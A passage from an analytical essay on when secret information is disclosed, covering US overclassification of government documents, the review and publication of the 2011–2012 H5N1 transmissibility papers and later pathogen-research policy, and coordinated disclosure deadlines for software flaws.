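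A bigger problem is the shift to derivative decisions. An official can write a decision into a classification guide once, and other employees can then apply it thousands of times. There were about five derivative decisions for each original one in 1987, 340 in 2010 and 1,400 in 2016. Original decisions may therefore fall only because officials rely more on guides, while the government keeps just as many secrets.

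The doubt rule is also less useful to someone applying a classification guide, who is supposed to follow the guide rather than reconsider whether secrecy is needed. Yet some guides leave a lot to judgement. Goitein and Shapiro quote State Department criteria that called for classifying information about international disputes if its release might "inflame emotions", which an employee could apply to almost any frank account of a dispute.

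Figures for derivative classification are unreliable. Agencies estimate them from samples, and the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President* describes their accuracy as difficult to verify. In 2010, some agencies were still not counting all their classified electronic documents. In 2024, inspectors found that most of the hundreds of classified documents one agency had reported creating were email replies or forwards. The office said in its fiscal 2018 report that it was reforming its data collection. Its 2024 report gives the number of officials with original classification authority but no total for original or derivative decisions.

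The doubt rule may have made some officials more careful, but any effect was too small to distinguish in these figures from the effects of other changes.

### How much secrecy is needless

Officials who have worked with secrets give very high estimates of overclassification. Rodney McDaniel, a senior member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, thought only 10% of classification was for the legitimate protection of secrets. A top Pentagon official under George W. Bush put overclassification at 50%. In 1970, a Pentagon task force led by the physicist Frederick Seitz reported that the government could cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. Goitein and Shapiro, who collect these estimates, use a deliberately low figure of 10% in one of their calculations, which still gives more than seven million needless classification decisions in fiscal 2010.

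These are impressions, and the people giving them may have been counting different things. One might count only documents that should never have been secret, while another might also count those that were secret for too long or at too high a level.

Officials sometimes classify obviously harmless information. The Navy kept a report on shark attacks secret until 1958, although it included an article from a museum magazine. After an American diplomat attended a wedding in Dagestan, in southern Russia, in 2006, the resulting cable included a classified paragraph on how families there celebrate weddings over three days. These examples don't show how often this happens.

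Release rates are firmer numbers, but they don't measure how many documents were wrongly classified in the first place. In fiscal 2016, agencies reviewed 248,413 pages after requests for declassification, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President*. They released 47% in full and 37% in part, and kept 15% entirely secret. But many requests concern old documents, which may have been dangerous when they were classified and become harmless since. Senator John Kerry's often-quoted remark has the same weakness. In 1993, after a Senate inquiry into missing soldiers, he said that at most a couple of hundred of the thousands of pages reviewed had any "current classification importance".

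The Pentagon Papers case is better evidence, because the government lawyer who assessed the documents had a strong incentive to find dangers in them. In 1971, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold had to ask the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the papers. He reviewed the items that defence, diplomatic and intelligence agencies wanted to protect, and quickly concluded that most posed no serious threat. The government eventually defended the secrecy of only a fraction of them. However, one famous case may not be representative of the government's secrets.

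Official inquiries also found excessive secrecy under very different rules. A Pentagon commission did so in 1985 under Reagan's order, Senator Moynihan's commission in 1997 under Clinton's, and the 9/11 Commission in 2004, after Bush had deleted the doubt rule. They did not measure how much secrecy was needless, so their findings can't show whether it rose or fell. But their agreement suggests that the rule alone was not enough to solve the problem.

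### The official's own choice

A simple model helps explain why officials classify too much. Suppose an official thinks a document has probability *p* of being sensitive. The official faces a personal penalty *L* for releasing a sensitive document, and a penalty *W* for classifying a harmless one, but only if someone catches the mistake, which happens with probability *a*.

The expected penalty is *pL* for releasing the document and (1 − *p*)*aW* for classifying it. An official who cares only about avoiding penalties will therefore choose secrecy when

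*p* > *aW* / (*L* + *aW*).

If officials face no penalty for needless secrecy, *W* is zero and so is the threshold. Any risk at all then justifies classifying the document. Officials seem to have faced almost no penalty, since in 2011 Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job or the authority to classify for overclassifying.

The formal penalties had grown over the years. President Nixon's order provided for a reprimand for repeated abuse. Carter added suspension without pay, removal from the job and loss of the authority to classify. These penalties have little effect on an official's choice if agencies don't look for needless secrecy. When the oversight office visited 18 agencies in fiscal 2005, seven had no self-inspection programme, and another seven had programmes that included no review of classified documents.

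Suppose an official takes "no significant doubt" to mean being at least 70% sure that a document is sensitive. Self-interest would lead to the same decision only if the model's threshold were also 0.7. If the chance of being caught is 1%, *W* would then have to be about 233 times *L*, which is hardly possible when *L* may already include losing one's job.

Catching more needless classifications would help more than raising the penalty for them. If someone caught every one, *W* would have to be only 2.3 times *L*. Equal penalties would still not be enough, because they would set the threshold at 50%, compared with about 1% when the chance of being caught is 1%.

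The model also has to include time. Suppose checking a document before release takes the official *c* in extra work, while classifying it takes a few clicks. The expected loss from releasing it is then *pL* + *c*, and the threshold falls to (*aW* − *c*) / (*L* + *aW*). If *c* is larger than *aW*, secrecy is the easier choice even when the official is certain that the document is harmless. For example, if the penalty for needless secrecy equals 20 hours of extra work and the chance of being caught is 1%, secrecy is easier whenever the check would take more than 12 minutes.

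The model leaves out that real officials also care about doing the job properly. A doubt rule can influence officials who want to follow it, but it has little effect on those who respond mainly to the penalties, the chance of being caught or the time a check takes, because it changes none of these. Training could have made more officials take the rule seriously, but Goitein and Shapiro report that training mostly stressed protecting secrets and taught little or nothing about the limits on creating them.

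### Status, embarrassment and haste

Some officials gain from secrecy in ways unrelated to security. A retired intelligence official told a journalist that colleagues classified documents to keep them from getting lost in the paperwork. Readers took classified papers and their authors more seriously. A general told one expert on secrecy that he read only documents marked Top Secret.

Agencies also compete by restricting access to information. Former intelligence officers told *The Washington Post* that the CIA had raised the classification of some of its most sensitive information to keep it from staff at the National Counterterrorism Center, whose job was to bring together what different agencies knew about terrorism. A former CIA official described the same tactic against critics inside the government, moving an operation into a secret channel the critic could not access.

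Secrecy can also hide mistakes and misconduct. In 1947, an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In the 1950s, the government classified photographs of military cargo planes that it had turned into plush passenger aircraft. When a congressman wrote to ask about them, someone stamped his letter "Secret".

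The current order's ban on such uses of secrecy is hard to enforce because it depends on the official's motive. An official who can think of any plausible security reason can claim it was the real one. Griswold came to believe that people who classify documents worry mainly about embarrassment. But his experience came largely from disputes over secrets, where embarrassing documents are probably more common than in ordinary files.

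Haste may account for more needless classification than status or embarrassment. Former officials in the defence secretary's office admitted that, when short of time, they classified almost everything they wrote before a decision was final. Many classified computer systems offer a default level in a drop-down menu, which can make it quicker to classify something that doesn't need it. The oversight office recommends such tools because they help people mark documents correctly, and in 2017 it found fewer marking errors at agencies that used them.

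Most of this behaviour falls outside the doubt rule, which is aimed at a conscientious official who has considered whether a document needs protection and is still unsure. Uncertainty about the document doesn't stop someone who is hiding a mistake or trying to impress a superior, and someone in a hurry may never consider the question.

### Why so few people object

People who read a needlessly secret document can challenge its classification to correct the mistake, but they rarely do. Of the 722 formal challenges in fiscal 2010, about 16%, or roughly 116, succeeded at least in part. If a tenth of that year's 77 million classification decisions were needless, there was about one successful challenge for every 66,000 needless decisions. If *a* in the model were that low, *W* would have to be about 155,000 times *L* to produce a threshold of 0.7.

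This overstates the problem somewhat, because people also raise objections informally, and correcting one classification guide can change the classification of many documents. But some formal challenges argue that information should be more secret, so not every successful challenge reduces secrecy.

Many employees did not know they could challenge a classification, and some agencies had no procedure for it. Employees who did know had little to gain and risked annoying a colleague or superior.

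Differences between agencies suggest that local habits affect how often staff challenge classification decisions. In fiscal 2017, the Defense Department reported 677 of the government's 721 challenges, while the six largest intelligence agencies together reported three. Most of the Defense Department's challenges usually come from a single command, the US Pacific Command, according to the oversight office's 2016 report. Its staff probably knew how to object and expected superiors to accept it, since one command is unlikely to have seen most of the government's mistakes.

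The success rate of challenges to classification decisions fell from 17.5% in 2016 to 8% in 2017. Agencies judge challenges to their own decisions first, and few cases go beyond the agency, so the low rate may not mean that secrecy was justified in most of the disputed cases.

### Inspections and appeals since 2024

More recent inspections found many errors, though not necessarily much needless classification. In fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the 161 classified documents it checked at five agencies. The most common was a missing list of sources on a document that cited "multiple sources". Other documents had the wrong period of secrecy, or errors in the lines stating who had classified them and on what basis.

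A document's label can be correct or faulty regardless of whether its contents need to be secret. Inspectors also look for overclassified and underclassified documents, but the office did not publish a separate rate for either, so the 34% is not an estimate of overclassification.

The errors still matter because a reader needs the source list to trace a secret back to the original decision and challenge it. A wrong date can also keep a harmless document secret longer than anyone intended.

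These documents also shouldn't be treated as typical, because four of the five agencies mainly used secrets that other agencies had produced, and inspectors had trouble finding documents to check. The 34% therefore isn't proof that agencies have improved since fiscal 2009, when three-quarters of the 15 agencies reviewed had discrepancies in more than half of the documents inspected.

The classification guides are more worrying, because a fault in a guide can affect every document that relies on it. The office examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found deficiencies in eight. Some faults were formal, such as a missing signature, but three guides gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the person using them. An employee with a vague guide and no time to ask questions has an obvious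 reason to classify.

Inspectors also found officials who held original classification authority but didn't use it. One agency had four, none of whom had made a classification decision in nearly 15 years. Its employees didn't use its classification guide, and those the inspectors interviewed didn't know it existed. Across the government, 1,661 officials held original authority in 2024, and the office concluded that many did not need it. Removing authority from officials who never use it would be sensible but would hardly reduce the number of secrets.

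The oversight office can recommend changes, but it can't punish anyone. When it followed up with agencies in fiscal 2017, they had dealt with only 39% of earlier findings.

The Public Interest Declassification Board made overclassification one of its priorities for 2025. In its May 2026 report, the board complains that 17 interview transcripts from the 9/11 Commission, including those of the president and vice president, are still classified against the commission's stated wishes. The board treats such delays as signs of wider failings, but gives no new estimate of how much secrecy is unnecessary.

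On 17 August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office issued new procedures for the interagency panel that hears appeals. The panel will look for rulings that can settle several cases at once. Its staff will require agencies to confirm that they have changed their classification guides to match, and inspectors will help check that the guides are up to date. If this works, one successful appeal could prevent many future documents from being classified, instead of only releasing one old file.

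The procedures may do less to reduce the backlog. When an agency has missed its deadline, the panel can now vote to send the appeal back to it for a decision. Staff will monitor the agency's progress, but the person who asked for the document may just have to wait again. The reform also adds no penalty for the official who classified the document, so *W* does not change.

### The case for caution

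Officials have good reasons to fear disclosure. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, named people in the Soviet Union who were working for the United States, and the Soviet government executed at least ten of them. An official who isn't sure whether a document could identify a source should not release it just because the chance is small.

Most documents contain nothing so dangerous, but it can be hard to tell from one page, because an adversary may learn something important by combining several individually harmless facts. Clinton's order allowed officials to classify such a collection if the combination revealed something new that met the ordinary standards for classification. A retired official or journalist who later sees one page may not know what it could have been combined with, and may therefore overestimate how much secrecy was needless. But an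 official can use the same argument to defend almost any secret, because nobody can list everything an adversary might already know.

Sometimes a small change can protect a secret without hiding the rest of a document. The Moynihan Commission described an agency memo about a family visiting day that was classified Confidential because the person who signed it worked under cover. The agency could have left out the signer's name and made the memo unclassified. An official in doubt should look for a solution like this before classifying a whole document.

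Reagan's 30-day rule was another reasonable way to handle doubt about whether to classify something. But agencies often miss deadlines, as the appeals backlog shows, so the delay can last much longer than 30 days.

Caution can also harm security. Before the September 11 attacks, the CIA did not tell the FBI that one future hijacker had entered the United States and that another had obtained a visa. The 9/11 Commission blamed a system that required people to show a need for information before they could see it. Overclassification makes this problem worse by applying that requirement to more information.

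Overclassification can also make leaks more likely. When routine work involves secret documents, more people need access to them, and by 2009 more than 2.4 million people were authorised to see them. The next year, WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Goitein and Shapiro argue that people who see too many pointless secrets lose respect for the rules that protect real secrets. They don't show that this caused any particular leak. A Pentagon committee gave the same warning in 1956, comparing overclassification to Prohibition, which many Americans ignored because they thought it unreasonable.

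## Publishing dangerous results in biology

Biologists gain jobs, grants and credit by publishing, whereas officials who classify documents gain little by releasing them. For most biological research in the United States, authors and journal editors, rather than officials, decide what to publish, sometimes with advice from a university, a funder or a federal board. A paper comes out unless its authors change their minds or every journal they try rejects it.

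### What journal editors agreed in 2003

The anthrax letters of 2001 led American politicians and scientists to ask whether journals might be helping terrorists. After a public workshop in Washington in January 2003, editors of *Science*, *Nature*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and other journals met with scientists and officials. In their *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003), they committed to publishing research in enough detail for others to reproduce it, but agreed that a paper should be modified or not published if an editor concludes that the potential harm of publishing it outweighs the potential benefit to society.

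This makes disclosure the default, with an exception when the harm from publishing would outweigh the benefit. Editors get no instructions for cases of doubt, and they don't have to give reasons or hear appeals. Nearly all the signatories agreed that some information was too dangerous to print, but they admitted that they could not yet capture it "with lists or definitions". The Bulletin of the World Health Organization (2003) quoted one description of the agreement as "work in progress" that had yet to define what a dangerous "cookbook" for terrorists would contain.

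The exception can also conflict with the commitment to reproducible detail, as the Microsoft team found when *Science* rejected its first, vague submission.

### H5N1 and the advice to redact

The US government can also ask the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, whether a paper is too dangerous to publish. The board only advises, and it had no legal authority over the two papers that brought it worldwide attention (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

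In 2007 the board proposed a system for reviewing "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment. According to *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal had still not received an official response in late 2011, when the board got its hardest case.

The case concerned H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science*, Kawaoka sent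 one to *Nature*, and officials asked the board to review them.

The board's 22 voting members and about two dozen others spent five and a half weeks on the papers, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work, judging that the harm of full publication exceeded the benefits. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that the recommendation was based on fears that a terrorist might use the details and that more laboratories might take up the work, making an accidental release more likely.

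The board's chair explained that people with a legitimate need to know should still get the details, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. But nobody had a system for sharing them selectively. Under the 1985 directive on fundamental research, the government could leave the work open or classify it, and Imperiale and Relman consider classification impractical for findings from open, international science. A voluntary arrangement would have needed someone to hold the details, vet applicants from many countries and deal with leaks. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) mentions complex questions, many of them legal, and calls a secure way of sharing such information essential.

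Under a doubt standard, the board would have had to ask whether there was significant doubt about the need to withhold the details. Some of the scientific argument was about a different question, how deadly the virus was. Of 577 people with confirmed infections by January 2012, 340 (59%) had died. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts that the virologist Peter Palese thought such estimates were too high because they missed mild cases, while other researchers defended a range of 30% to 80%. This dispute hardly affects the decision, because even a 1% death rate would mean 14 million deaths if a pandemic strain infected a fifth of the world's seven billion people.

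It mattered more whether the papers would help someone make a virus that was both deadly and able to spread through the air. In November the board believed they would, so on its own view of the facts it could have met the standard for withholding. But the researchers had not yet clarified their results, and the board could not promise that health officials would get the details. The researchers could clear up at least some of this within months, so the board's best option under a doubt standard was probably a short hold with a fixed end date, like the 30 days the classification order allows. A strict rule that allowed no delay might have led the board to publish before it knew what the experiments showed.

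### The reversal of March 2012

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues paused this kind of experiment for 60 days, which they later extended to about a year. In February the World Health Organization convened a panel that discussed unpublished data and, as MDedge reports, supported full publication. The authors revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review them again. At a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March, the board questioned the authors and consulted flu researchers, journal editors and security experts.

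This time the members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority concluded that neither revised paper appeared to describe a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so an attacker could not use the information immediately. They thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in flu viruses. They also feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding health information.

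The minority thought Fouchier's paper would be immediately useful to an attacker. They also expected less benefit from it, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance was too weak to catch a fast-spreading strain in time. Both papers came out later that year.

The board also changed how it described its test. It had earlier justified withholding on the ground that harm exceeded benefit. In March it supported unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose "a significant and near-term risk", or the risks were too great for any benefit to justify. This is closer to a disclosure default, because a small excess of harm over benefit would no longer be enough to withhold results. New facts and the more permissive test both favoured publication, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

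A doubt standard would have led to the same result in March, because the need to withhold a paper is in significant doubt when 12 of 18 well-informed people are not convinced of it. The cost-benefit rule could have led to the opposite result. Suppose an outsider gave every member's view equal weight, and the majority thought publication would add no harm. Expected harm would then be a third of the minority's estimate, and the outsider should have favoured withholding if that estimate was more than three times the benefit. It might well have been, given the possibility of a pandemic. The board explained both positions in words, without figures that would let anyone check this.

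The members were firmer about one item. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that they had heard additional information from Fouchier that they wanted left out of the paper. They thought it could help someone build a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne. A doubt standard applied to each item separately would probably also have allowed this information to be withheld.

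### Fixing the DNA-screening flaw before publishing it

By 2025 someone had built the kind of controlled-sharing system the board had asked for. The Microsoft team's paper in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, reports that patches to DNA companies' screening software greatly improved detection of the AI-redesigned toxins most likely to work. The team, which included scientists from Twist Bioscience and other DNA companies, worked in confidence for ten months and disclosed the software flaw only after companies had widely adopted the fixes.

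Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts that Jacob Beal, who worked on the patches at RTX BBN Technologies, asked who could safely be told in the meantime. The team decided based on how much harm telling someone could add. It was willing to include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since telling them would reveal little they couldn't find out alone.

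The patches work only on orders that a company screens. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) warns that most screening is still voluntary and uneven. A US standard that took effect on 13 October 2026 calls for companies to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble any on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that eleven days before the standard took effect, the government still had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to comply.

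#### Review before publication

The team asked government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts what it should publish. James Diggans of Twist described the process at the 2025 National Academies workshop. Reviewers' opinions varied widely, depending on their tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had an outsized influence because the team kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied.

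This gives each reviewer a veto, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If ten reviewers each had an independent 10% chance of objecting to a harmless detail, there would be a 65% chance that at least one objected. A team that consults more people will therefore publish less, even if no reviewer is especially cautious. Diggans wanted formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard.

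The reviewers also couldn't test their fears, because nobody could make the redesigned proteins in a laboratory to find out whether they would be effective weapons. The team had no standard for deciding whether to withhold results when in doubt.

The company EvolutionaryScale had an easier time when it asked experts about releasing an AI model of proteins. Nick Sofroniew, who described the review at the same workshop, said the company asked the experts to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed fairly readily. The case may simply have been easier, but a doubt standard would narrow the question similarly by requiring an objector to describe a particular harm.

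#### Who can get the withheld material

IBBIS, the nonprofit that holds the Microsoft team's sensitive data and code, sorts them into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the working software. Its expert committee admits only legitimate scientists doing relevant research, and the terms of the agreement they sign depend on what they will receive. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Horvitz believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse such an arrangement.

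The H5N1 details would have been much harder to share this way. The US government had funded the research, so its own directive limited the restrictions it could impose, and health officials in every country with infected birds had a claim to the information. The Microsoft team had corporate money and fewer likely applicants. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, told the workshop that academic researchers and small start-ups can't afford such systems and that government funders would have to help pay for them.

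### US policy moves upstream

Since 2012, US policy has mostly tried to prevent dangerous results instead of restricting them afterwards. The day before the board's reversal, the government issued a policy for federally funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. If one of seven effects was likely, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, the funder had to assess the risks before paying for the work. A second policy in 2014 required universities and other institutions to review such research themselves.

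In 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services tightened its conditions for funding H5N1 research. It would fund work that made the virus more transmissible only if, among other things, the researchers expected to share the results broadly. This condition applies a disclosure default before the experiment begins, because a project whose results would be too dangerous to publish shouldn't be funded. It does not help with dangerous results that nobody expected.

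Another of those conditions was that the virus could arise in nature. Epstein considers this the most important one, because studying a virus that would never otherwise exist creates a danger without preparing anyone for a natural one. He criticises the government's May 2024 policy for leaving it out. That policy merged the earlier rules, covered only government-funded research, and required that the benefits of making a potential pandemic pathogen justify the risk.

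On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a stop to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible. According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended support for this work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. The replacement for the 2024 policy came on 20 July 2026.

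The United States Government's new policy (2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, helping it resist vaccines and recreating an extinct one. A new federal panel must review research that might come close to the ban. The table shows who decides at each stage, including publication, which the policy leaves to journals.

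| Stage | Who decides | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying for federal funds | Lead researcher, in writing | Whether the work meets, or might meet, the definition of dangerous research |
| Institutional review of flagged work | At least five scientific experts, working with the researcher | Risks against benefits, with a plan to avoid the banned outcomes |
| Funding | Federal agency, on the panel's recommendation | No funding for work that meets the definition |
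| During the work | Lead researcher | Stop at once if the work may meet the definition, and report it within 24 hours |
| Publication | Journal editor | Whether potential harm outweighs potential benefit, under the 2003 statement |

Under the policy, an outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". Doubt therefore counts against the research, since experts need not be confident that the outcome will happen. They can still disregard outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This threshold is one way to set the minimum evidence that a precautionary rule needs.

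The policy is much less strict about publication. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks for them, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, states that the policy is not meant to impede researchers' ability to publish. But an information hazard is one of the harmful consequences that can bring research under the ban, so a funder could refuse a project partly because of what its paper would reveal. The policy also directs institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, without defining it.

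#### Too strict or too lax?

Scientists have disagreed about such limits for years. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the Cambridge Working Group urged a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits and compared the work with safer methods. Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that the research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely. They added that the risks and benefits are hard to assess in advance because the results are often unexpected.

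The American Society for Microbiology objects that the 2026 policy defines the restricted research too broadly and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers about what the government will fund.

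The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson thinks earlier oversight was far too weak. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) welcomes the ban and the decision to review borderline projects individually. *The Fauci factor* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) complains that nobody weighed the risks of the H5N1 experiments against their benefits beforehand. He also notes that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, and argues that such experiments can't predict what will happen in nature. If he is right, the board's majority overestimated the benefit of publishing the papers, though better surveillance could be worth having even if it predicts nothing.

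The new policy is too recent to judge by its results. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency issued its own guidance, which was due in mid-November. NIH does not seem to have published that guidance by early December, though another passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days, which would run to mid-January 2027.

### Restricting the data that AI models learn from

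The 2026 policy does not ban purely computational work, such as designing a new virus on a computer, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy does apply if researchers plan to produce what they design. A White House group is to monitor AI in biology, but for now developers mostly set their own limits on what their models learn.

EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data for its protein model ESM-3 and filtered out words related to pathogens. The model kept most of its usefulness but got worse at some tasks, such as predicting how well a virus would thrive. Sofroniew acknowledged that the filtering made the model less valuable to scientists who study viruses or develop vaccines, and said the company would reconsider it for future models.

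In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposed in *Science* that access to biological data should depend on how much the data could add to an AI model's dangerous abilities. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, follow the example of the safety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens.

Such a scheme preserves a disclosure default only if data that nobody has assessed start at the open level. A few dangerous datasets may be released that way. But if data have to wait for an assessment, a shortage of reviewers could keep harmless data restricted for years, as happened with declassification.

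The scheme also needs a rule for data that fall between two levels. The US order on classified information directs officials to choose the lower one. Doing so is riskier for training data, which nobody can recall after release. A better rule might put doubtful data at the higher level for a fixed period, then move them down unless someone has found a reason not to. Restrictions will also be more effective for new measurements than for old ones, since anyone can already copy sequences from public databases.

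### Careers, late review and few precedents

A scientist who withholds a result may lose a publication and get nothing in return. Hiring committees can count papers, and many now credit open-source tools, but may not give the same credit for data that only vetted colleagues can see. Microsoft's team could spend up to two years on the question of release, whereas a doctoral student with a fixed-term grant usually can't. A journal can reduce the loss by publishing the main paper and accepting restricted access to the rest, as *Science* did.

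Review at the publication stage also comes late. By then the team has done the work, colleagues may have heard about it, and the authors have strong reasons to defend it. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference before the board gave any advice. The board wrote in 2012 that people should identify such problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready. Editors also have less control than in 2003, because authors can post a preprint without asking a journal. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that many developers of AI tools for biology don't care about publications and put their work straight online.

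The 2026 policy gives lead researchers a reason to look for danger earlier. They must attest in writing whether their project meets the definition, and they could lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report dangerous research. The federal panel may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project is harmless. A researcher who needlessly flags a project faces no penalty, but has to prepare a full assessment and wait for a review that should take up to 90 days. Some will flag harmless projects to be safe, and others will avoid the subject altogether. The policy doesn't hold anyone responsible when research is abandoned without good reason.

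Reviewers have little experience to guide them. Imperiale and Relman list several disputed papers from before 2017, including one on a mousepox virus that turned out unexpectedly deadly and one on how someone might contaminate the milk supply. They found that scientists and journals had handled each one ad hoc. In one case, the discoverers of a new botulinum toxin voluntarily withheld its genetic sequence because existing treatments apparently did not work against it. Because that danger is specific, the sequence could be published once a treatment works. If journals recorded such reasons and shared them with other editors, reviewers could compare new cases with earlier ones.

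## Disclosing software flaws and weaknesses in cryptography

Computer security has a shared routine for disclosing flaws, which biology lacks, and people have followed it often enough to leave records of the results. The routine fits less well in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them, because replacing a weak method can take years when so many products depend on it.

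### From private report to publication

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw first reports it privately to the vendor, the company or volunteer group that maintains the software. The vendor then has a set period to write a patch and send it to users. After that, the finder publishes the details so that other people can check the patch and look for similar flaws. If the vendor does nothing, the finder publishes when the period ends.

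Some finders report a flaw through a coordinator, for instance because it affects many vendors. One of the oldest coordinators is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC passes a report to the affected vendors as soon as it practically can, and tries to tell them before it publishes. It may also tell trusted people who can help with a solution, such as outside experts and vendors whose products the flaw doesn't affect. When a vendor disputes its assessment, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's view as well.

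In October 2000, CERT/CC introduced a 45-day deadline for disclosing flaws, which still applies whether or not a patch exists (CERT/CC, 2000). Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if the vendor releases a patch within that time, the team waits 30 days after the release before publishing details, so that users can install it. For example, if the patch comes out on day 47, the team publishes the details on day 77. If there is still no patch on day 90, it normally publishes them that day.

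| Situation | Project Zero | CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for a patch | 90 days | 45 days |
| Vendor patches in time | Details follow 30 days after the patch | Details follow on day 45, unless the two sides agree another date |
| Vendor needs a little longer | Up to 14 more days on request, if the patch will be ready by then | Negotiable |
| Attackers already use the flaw | 7 days, with up to 3 more | Probably sooner than 45 days |
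| The fix requires changing a standard | No special rule | Later than 45 days |

The exceptions mostly depend on how much harm publication would add. The deadline gets shorter once attackers are using a flaw, because silence then mainly keeps it from people who could protect themselves. CERT/CC waits longer when a fix is hard, because publication would leave users exposed for longer. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* also allows early release when a vendor fails to respond, acts in bad faith or denies that the flaw exists. Without that exception, a vendor could delay publication until the deadline by not responding.

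CERT/CC doesn't publish every report. It can decline one because the flaw is minor or because it has little to add, but then recommends that the finder contact the vendor directly. The finder can still publish the result.

### Why a clock makes publication the real default

A disclosure deadline doesn't depend on a queue of reviewers, as a declassification date does. The finder already has a write-up and needs nobody's permission to publish it, so the flaw becomes public if the vendor does nothing. The vendor also can't renew the secrecy with a notice, as agencies do with patent secrecy orders. Project Zero grants its 14-day extension only to a vendor whose patch is nearly ready.

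A disclosure deadline makes sense only as a policy for all flaws, because its main benefit comes from the vendors who hurry to release a patch before it passes. If a vendor still needs another month on the last day, publishing gives attackers a month in which users have no patch, while waiting does little harm unless someone else finds the flaw. A team that applied the cost-benefit rule to each flaw separately would therefore often wait, and vendors would learn that they could always have another month.

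CERT/CC's further reason is that, in its experience, finders who see no responsible way to publish a flaw often feel forced to release it themselves to put pressure on the vendor, sometimes with working attack code. If that is right, permanent secrecy isn't a realistic option, and the choice is between publishing on a known date and having the flaw released at a bad time. CERT/CC also thinks a deadline shorter than 45 days wouldn't help, because large organisations already struggle to meet the 45-day limit.

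### How often vendors meet the deadline

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a running list of its reports and their outcomes, showed 63 reports from 2026 that vendors had closed or whose deadline had passed by 3 November. Vendors closed 54 of them (86%) within 90 days and three more after 94, 95 and 101 days, all within the longest extension allowed. The other six were still open. Another 44 reports were open but had not reached their deadline.

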